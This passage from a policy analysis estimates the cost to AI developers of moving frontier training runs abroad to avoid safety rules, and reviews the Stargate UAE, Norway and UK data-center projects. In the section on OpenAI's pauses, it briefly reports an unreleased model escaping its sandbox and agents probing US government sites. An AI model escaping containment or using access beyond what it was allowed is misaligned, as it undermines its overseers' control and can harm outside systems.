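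| Extra cost | Move within weeks | Next run, within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One or two weeks of testing with a cluster idle | $0.2–0.45 billion | None, since a new cluster at home needs testing too |
| Difference in rent | $0.8–3.2 billion | A saving of $0.3 billion to a cost of $0.3 billion |
| Unused capacity at home | $0–3.2 billion | $0–0.64 billion |
| Adapting software to different chips | Not feasible in time | $0–0.05 billion |
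| Total | $1.0–6.9 billion | A saving of $0.3 billion to a cost of $1.0 billion |

The software figure is based on 100 engineers working for six months at $1 million each per year. Sending the data costs at most a few million dollars, too little to affect the totals. The top of the range for a move within weeks requires both doubled rent and an unused home cluster, so a cost nearer $2 billion seems more likely.

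The extra cost per run is much smaller when spread over the many runs a site can host in several years. Scaling the Carnegie results up to 360 MW and dividing them among the 43 hundred-day runs that fit in twelve years gives a saving of about $30 million per run in a peaceful UAE, or an extra cost of about $65 million per run if the war is long. The delay alone would add about $75 million per run at a German site that opened 18 months after an American one. These amounts are 1 or 2 percent of the reference run's rental cost.

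Averaging obscures two problems with a German site, however. The developer would have to wait the extra 18 months before its first run there, and by then the site might be too small for a frontier run. It would also have to raise roughly $11 billion for a 360 MW site, at Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt. Few developers could pay that without partners, although not all of it should be counted as the cost of avoiding one rule, because the owner could keep renting out the site afterwards.

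### The delays OpenAI has accepted

OpenAI's recent pauses are evidence of how much delay a leading developer will tolerate. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered part of the company's reinforcement learning.

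The September pause was broader. It followed the DNS failure of September 20 and lasted until October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluation, and also stopped running its most capable models with access to tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. ChatGPT and the public API kept working. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run and planned to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

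If a cluster large enough for the reference run had stood idle throughout both pauses, the lost computing time would have been worth about $800 million. The true loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI was short of capacity and could have used many of the chips to serve customers. Abandoning a run could be more expensive than pausing it, since every ten days of work on a cluster of that size uses $320 million of computing time.

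OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company expects to pause training again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

These pauses lasted about as long as it might take to restart a run in an unfamiliar foreign data center (one or two weeks). The delay from a quick move would therefore not by itself stop a developer from moving. But the pauses also suggest that a safety rule that delays a developer by a couple of weeks is not enough to make it leave.

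OpenAI's voluntary pause was easier to accept than a compulsory one would be, because OpenAI could decide when to resume. Its largest competitor was also slowing down. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. OpenAI still described its pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage, but it would also make a foreign cluster more valuable to any company that could get one.

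### When leaving would cost less than complying

Published estimates of compliance costs, which mostly cover paperwork and staff, are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier run. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners put the cost of setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI at €193,000 to €330,000. Their estimate was for ordinary companies, and a frontier developer would need far more documentation and testing. Even spending $50 million would add less than 2 percent to the reference run's rental cost, and it would be a twentieth of the lowest estimate for a move within weeks.

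Safety measures that use computing power cost more. Monitoring like OpenAI's adds 16 percent to the reinforcement learning stage, which would cost about $260 million if that stage were half the reference run. A developer wouldn't necessarily save this money by moving, since it has its own reasons to detect a model that is trying to escape.

Some developers already favor rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI seems unlikely to spend a billion dollars to escape a requirement it proposed, although it might object to how a regulator applied it.

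Delay is the cost most likely to change the comparison between home and abroad. An idle cluster costs $32 million a day at rental prices, so a move completed within weeks costs as much as 31 days of idleness at the low end of the range and about seven months at the high end. On these figures, a rule that held up a run for two weeks would not justify an emergency move. But the rental price may greatly understate what a day is worth to a developer in a close race. A developer that valued each day at five times the rent would recover the cost of the cheapest move by avoiding about six days of delay.

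Lifland and colleagues propose limiting developers to at most 5 percent of their computing power for training, which could make moving a run abroad worthwhile. A developer with as many chips as Colossus 2 could then train on about 74,000 H100-equivalents, and the reference run would take around 450 days instead of 100. Avoiding a delay of nearly a year is worth more than even the most expensive move in the table would cost. The developer would still need to find a foreign cluster, and it would gain nothing if the 5 percent limit also applied to its chips abroad.

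## What Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway show about why labs build abroad

In 2025 OpenAI announced large data centers in Abu Dhabi and near Narvik, in northern Norway. Foreign money, relations with governments and access to new customers explain these projects better than a desire to avoid regulation. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence of AI chips running at either site, and OpenAI had not reached an agreement with the owner of the Norwegian site.

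### OpenAI for Countries

Stargate is OpenAI's name for its network of data centers, which it launched in the United States in January 2025 with a budget of up to $500 billion. In May, OpenAI started a second program, OpenAI for Countries, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as modeled on the first. Through this program, OpenAI helps participating countries build their own AI infrastructure, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives an initial goal of ten partnerships.

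Other companies own the buildings in both Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway. The Stargate label does not mean that OpenAI owns a site, pays for it or has a contract to use it.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. On May 22, 2025, a week after the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster there. Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* lists them as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The companies expected the first 200 MW to start in 2026 but gave no date for the full 1 GW, according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*.

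In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI called the Emirati and American halves of the deal "dual investments" but gave the size of only the Abu Dhabi one. Earlier that year, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much of the American investment was new.

OpenAI also gained a national customer, announcing that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that this meant free access to an enhanced version, but OpenAI's announcement promises only access.

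OpenAI will probably be a tenant in Abu Dhabi, using chips that G42 owns. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $37.9 billion, while Reuters reported $30 billion. OpenAI has not published how much of the 1 GW it must take or for how long. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected large American cloud companies to sell services to the region from the wider campus.

By December 2026 the first 200 MW of the project was close to opening. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, had finished the two buildings that will hold it. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before customers start work. With three weeks of the year left, the companies could still open it in 2026 as planned or miss that date by a few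 months. Iran had publicly named the site as a target, so either would be a good result.

The other 800 MW is less certain. Telecompaper reports that Khazna was only starting to mobilize for the next phase. If that phase is the rest of Stargate UAE, the builders have about 13 months to meet Epoch AI's median date of January 2028. Abilene took that long to get just its first 147 MW running.

### Stargate Norway

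On July 31, 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, its first European project, with the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker. They planned a 230 MW site at Kvandal, outside Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and another 290 MW later. Nscale would design and build the site and own it equally with Aker.

Their actual commitments were much smaller, at about $1 billion for the first 20 MW, less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW, according to the joint press release (Nscale, 2025). The site would grow "as customer contracts are secured". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* says that the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" (a customer that agrees in advance to buy capacity). This wording did not commit OpenAI to anything, although Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) later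 described OpenAI as the planned anchor customer.

Microsoft signed first, agreeing by October 2025 to take about 52,000 Nvidia GB300s at Narvik, according to Nscale (2025). That was half the number of chips in the original plan, so the site had a large customer months before OpenAI's role became doubtful.

On April 14, 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would also rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Stargate Norway, starting in 2027. The deal added to an earlier Microsoft commitment worth $6.2 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had negotiated for capacity at the site but had not reached an agreement.

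OpenAI denied that it was pulling out. A spokesperson told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*) that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing power there through Microsoft, as it does elsewhere. Microsoft's Jon Tinter said the chips would serve its customers as demand grows across Europe. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, also pointed to customer demand.

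These statements are compatible, since Microsoft could rent some of the capacity to OpenAI, but they do not explain why the direct talks failed. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused a similar British project, citing regulation and energy prices. OpenAI declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the same concerns applied in Norway. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still described OpenAI as a customer of the site in September, though it could only be an indirect one.

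In March 2026 Nscale took over the whole joint venture, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, with about 20 percent by October. In May, banks and other lenders committed $790 million to the site, with an option to double the loan and add 115 MW, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. In July Nscale and the regional energy company Nordkraft set up a company to run the site, with Nscale holding 51 percent (Nscale, 2026).

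The site missed its original schedule. Nscale told National Technology News that it had postponed completion beyond 2026 to install Rubin chips, calling this a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft". The explanation is plausible, because a Rubin chip is more than three times as fast as a GB300. But several of Nscale's other projects have also run late, for reasons unrelated to chips.

Probably nothing is running at Narvik yet. Satellite images from July 5 showed no building operating, though the first building's cooling looked complete, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026). Epoch AI projected 92 MW and 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, but Norwegian reports suggest a later date. Fenstad writes that the contractor Hent had signed contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and planned to finish in 2027. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter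 i Bjerkvik* also gives 2027 as the expected start of production, and reports that Nscale must first build a seawater cooling system.

If Microsoft takes everything it has ordered, there will be little capacity left for anyone else. The 52,000 GB300s would need about 110 MW of IT power and the 30,000 Rubin chips about 92 MW, together most of the 230 MW. However, some of the Rubin chips may replace GB300s from the earlier order.

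### Possible reasons for building abroad

The table rates how well the public evidence supports each possible reason for the two projects. The ratings are judgments based on the companies' statements, their contracts and what they did later.

| Possible reason | Stargate UAE | Stargate Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign capital | Strong | Moderate |
| Electricity | Weak | Strong |
| New customers | Strong | Moderate |
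| National demand for local computing | Strong | Strong at first, weaker since April 2026 |
| Diplomacy | Strong | Weak |
| Nearness to users | Weak | Weak |
| Lighter safety rules | No evidence | No evidence |

OpenAI depends on other companies to buy its chips and buildings, and building abroad gives it access to foreign capital. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and its partners have to finance the site, which costs $30 billion or more, and OpenAI pays for its share over time. The Norwegian site relied on Aker, Nordic banks and Norway's state export credit agency for funding. European money funds the European half of Nscale's business (The Next Web, 2026).

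But a company can get foreign money without putting its chips abroad. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a British company, $45 billion for computing power. Fenstad reports that the contract runs for six years and that the capacity is in West Virginia. Nscale is therefore raising money to build a site in the United States for an American developer. The Emirati investment in American Stargate sites is similar, though the UAE may have made it in exchange for a large site at home.

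**Electricity.** Both OpenAI and Nscale named Narvik's cheap hydropower as a reason for choosing it. Epoch AI puts the price there at 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe. For a 230 MW site running all year, a difference of 5 cents is worth

230,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $100 million

which is useful but small next to Microsoft's $6.2 billion commitment. The fact that power was available at all probably mattered more, since Nscale has struggled to get it in Britain. Cheap power was still not enough to make OpenAI sign.

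In its announcement about Abu Dhabi, OpenAI did not mention electricity as an attraction. The Commerce Department mentioned the campus's mix of nuclear, solar and gas power, but as a way to limit emissions. The UAE's small estimated speed advantage does not explain the choice either.

**New customers and local computing.** OpenAI hoped that the UAE would use its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the Abu Dhabi cluster would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times.

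The projected 2 million H100-equivalents come to about one for every five or six of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents, which is more than the country needs for itself. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Either exports to the region or training would explain the size of the site, though G42 and its partners have not presented training as the purpose.

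In Norway the partners promised computing capacity for "sovereign AI workloads", meaning work that customers want to keep under local or European control. Norwegian startups and researchers would get priority, and users in Britain and northern Europe could have what was left. OpenAI also pointed to its existing market in Norway, where it said weekly ChatGPT users had quadrupled in a year.

Nscale put less emphasis on the site's local purpose after Microsoft took the place intended for OpenAI. In its April 2026 announcement, the company mentioned neither sovereignty nor priority for Norwegians. It had also changed its standard description of its infrastructure from "sovereign-grade" to "enterprise-grade." The site will probably still serve Norwegian customers, but as part of Microsoft's European cloud business.

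**Diplomacy.** OpenAI wrote that it had developed the Emirati deal "in close coordination with the U.S. government" and thanked President Trump for making it possible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fox Business that OpenAI for Countries was an effort to work with "allies and partners" (*Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*). Personal ties may also have helped. Altman has called Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, "a dear personal friend" (The National, 2025).

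The order in which the countries joined is further evidence that the US government could decide which of OpenAI's chosen foreign partners got chips quickly. According to Capacity, earlier reports had suggested that OpenAI was considering Britain, France and Germany, but the UAE joined first, shortly after the Trump administration said it would drop the Biden-era chip rules.

Diplomacy was much less important in Norway. OpenAI said it would discuss AI adoption with Norwegian officials, but the main agreement was between private companies, and the project continued without OpenAI as a direct customer.

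OpenAI and the Commerce Department both pointed out that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles (3,200 km) of the UAE. A service responds faster when it runs closer to its users. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 km through fiber and back, compared with about 110 milliseconds between New York and Abu Dhabi and back. Saving less than a tenth of a second helps with live speech, but a user waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice. Laws and contracts that require data to stay in a region are a better reason to build near customers.

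### Training or serving users

The partners' public statements mostly describe serving users. In their joint announcement of Stargate UAE, they promised "low latency inferencing", which means running finished models with little delay. The Commerce Department used similar language about the campus. Microsoft said it wanted the chips in Narvik, Norway, for its customers.

A few statements are compatible with training at these sites. OpenAI described Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", and Nscale advertises its sites for both training and running models. But neither company has said it would train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi or Narvik.

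The hardware at both sites would allow a frontier training run. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's Emirati site would use GB300s, which developers use for both training and serving. With those chips, the first 200 MW would provide about 240,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the reference run in around 140 days. Microsoft's full order at Narvik comes to about 395,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish it in roughly 85 days. Both estimates assume that all the chips at a site are on one network and free for training.

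OpenAI has larger sites in the United States for its biggest runs. Abilene already has about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, will reach 2.9 million by late 2028, compared with 2 million in Abu Dhabi in early 2028. The Emirati site would still be large enough for useful training runs, so its size alone doesn't establish whether it is meant for training.

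Training and serving users also overlap. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as serving users, so OpenAI could use the Abu Dhabi chips for customers during busy hours and for generating training data at night. To serve its best models there, OpenAI would have to keep their weights on site, so it would already have accepted much of the security risk of training abroad.

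Both sites were probably meant mainly for serving customers, with training as a possible later use. A contract reserving a whole cluster for one developer's research would be evidence against this, but no such contract is public for either site.

### Whether safety rules played a part

Avoiding AI safety rules does not appear as a reason for building abroad in any of the public statements or news reports about the two projects. By itself, this is weak evidence that it wasn't a motive. A company that wanted to escape American law would be unlikely to say so in a press release, especially one that thanked the American president, and its contracts and internal plans are private.

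OpenAI announced both sites between May and July 2025, when no US federal or state law limited how companies trained frontier models. California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law that September, and the stricter bills now before Congress came a year later. OpenAI might have expected such rules eventually, but it had little regulation to avoid at the time.

The locations also make little sense as a way to avoid regulation. Stargate UAE needed American approval for its chips, which gave Washington more influence over the project than it would have had over a site in Texas. In Norway, the partners promised infrastructure "fully aligned with European regulatory frameworks". Norway is not in the European Union (EU), but it adopts most of the EU's market rules, and the EU's AI law already placed more duties on developers than American law did. Those duties depend mainly on where a company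 sells its models, so choosing Narvik made little difference to OpenAI's duties.

In the case of Stargate UK, regulation discouraged OpenAI from building abroad. When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, it blamed the "regulatory environment" along with energy prices. ITPro does not identify the rules, which could have concerned planning, copyright or something else. The episode still shows that OpenAI considers a host country's rules when deciding where to put a data center.

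The two projects therefore show why companies built abroad when no strict training-stage rule existed, but they are weak evidence of how a developer would react to one. A company can still use a site for something it did not plan when it signed the lease. If OpenAI gets its Abu Dhabi capacity in 2028 and Congress then restricts training in the United States, OpenAI will have those chips available regardless of its motives in 2025.

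Developers' future actions might provide better evidence. Avoiding regulation would become a much more likely motive if they reserved foreign clusters soon after a strict bill advanced, moved research staff to foreign subsidiaries, or asked for leases that let them switch suddenly from serving to training. None of this is publicly known to have happened at either site.

### Projects in Britain, Portugal and Saudi Arabia

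Britain is the clearest case of plans failing for lack of power. In September 2025 Microsoft and Nscale announced what they called the country's largest AI supercomputer, in Loughton, Essex. It was due to start in early 2027 with 50 MW and about 23,000 GB300s, but the date slipped to the second quarter after it emerged that Nscale had not applied for planning permission. By August 2026 delays to the 90 MW grid connection had forced Nscale to look for other sources of power, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*.

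Microsoft pulled out of its large deal with Nscale in October. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) reports that the site could not get grid power until the 2030s. Nscale said it would keep looking for alternatives, but it now needs another large customer. Stargate UK, a separate project, was still on hold in May after OpenAI paused it in April. Britain had a friendly government and plenty of demand for local computing, but these were not enough without affordable electricity.

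The Portuguese site at Sines has done better. Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 12,600 GB300s there from early 2026, and in May it announced more than 66,000 Rubin chips from late 2027 (Nscale, 2026). It plans to spend €465 million on a second building of 200 MW and €230 million on shared infrastructure. As in Norway, the companies say the chips are for Microsoft's European customers. The late-2027 start makes Epoch AI's projection of 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September look optimistic. A developer hoping to train at Sines within a year might have to wait a few months longer.

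Saudi Arabia is more like the UAE than Europe. Humain, Nvidia's state-backed Saudi partner, is trying to build a national AI industry with American chips. Its plans are good evidence of national demand and diplomacy, but weaker evidence of why an American developer would move abroad, because the buyer is Saudi.

Companies also cancel plans in the United States. In November 2026 Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site, which was worth tens of billions of dollars (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*). Microsoft had also walked away from the West Virginia capacity that Anthropic later rented, according to The Next Web. A customer that cancels a foreign project is not always rejecting the country. Sometimes it has decided that it needs fewer chips or can get them on better terms elsewhere.
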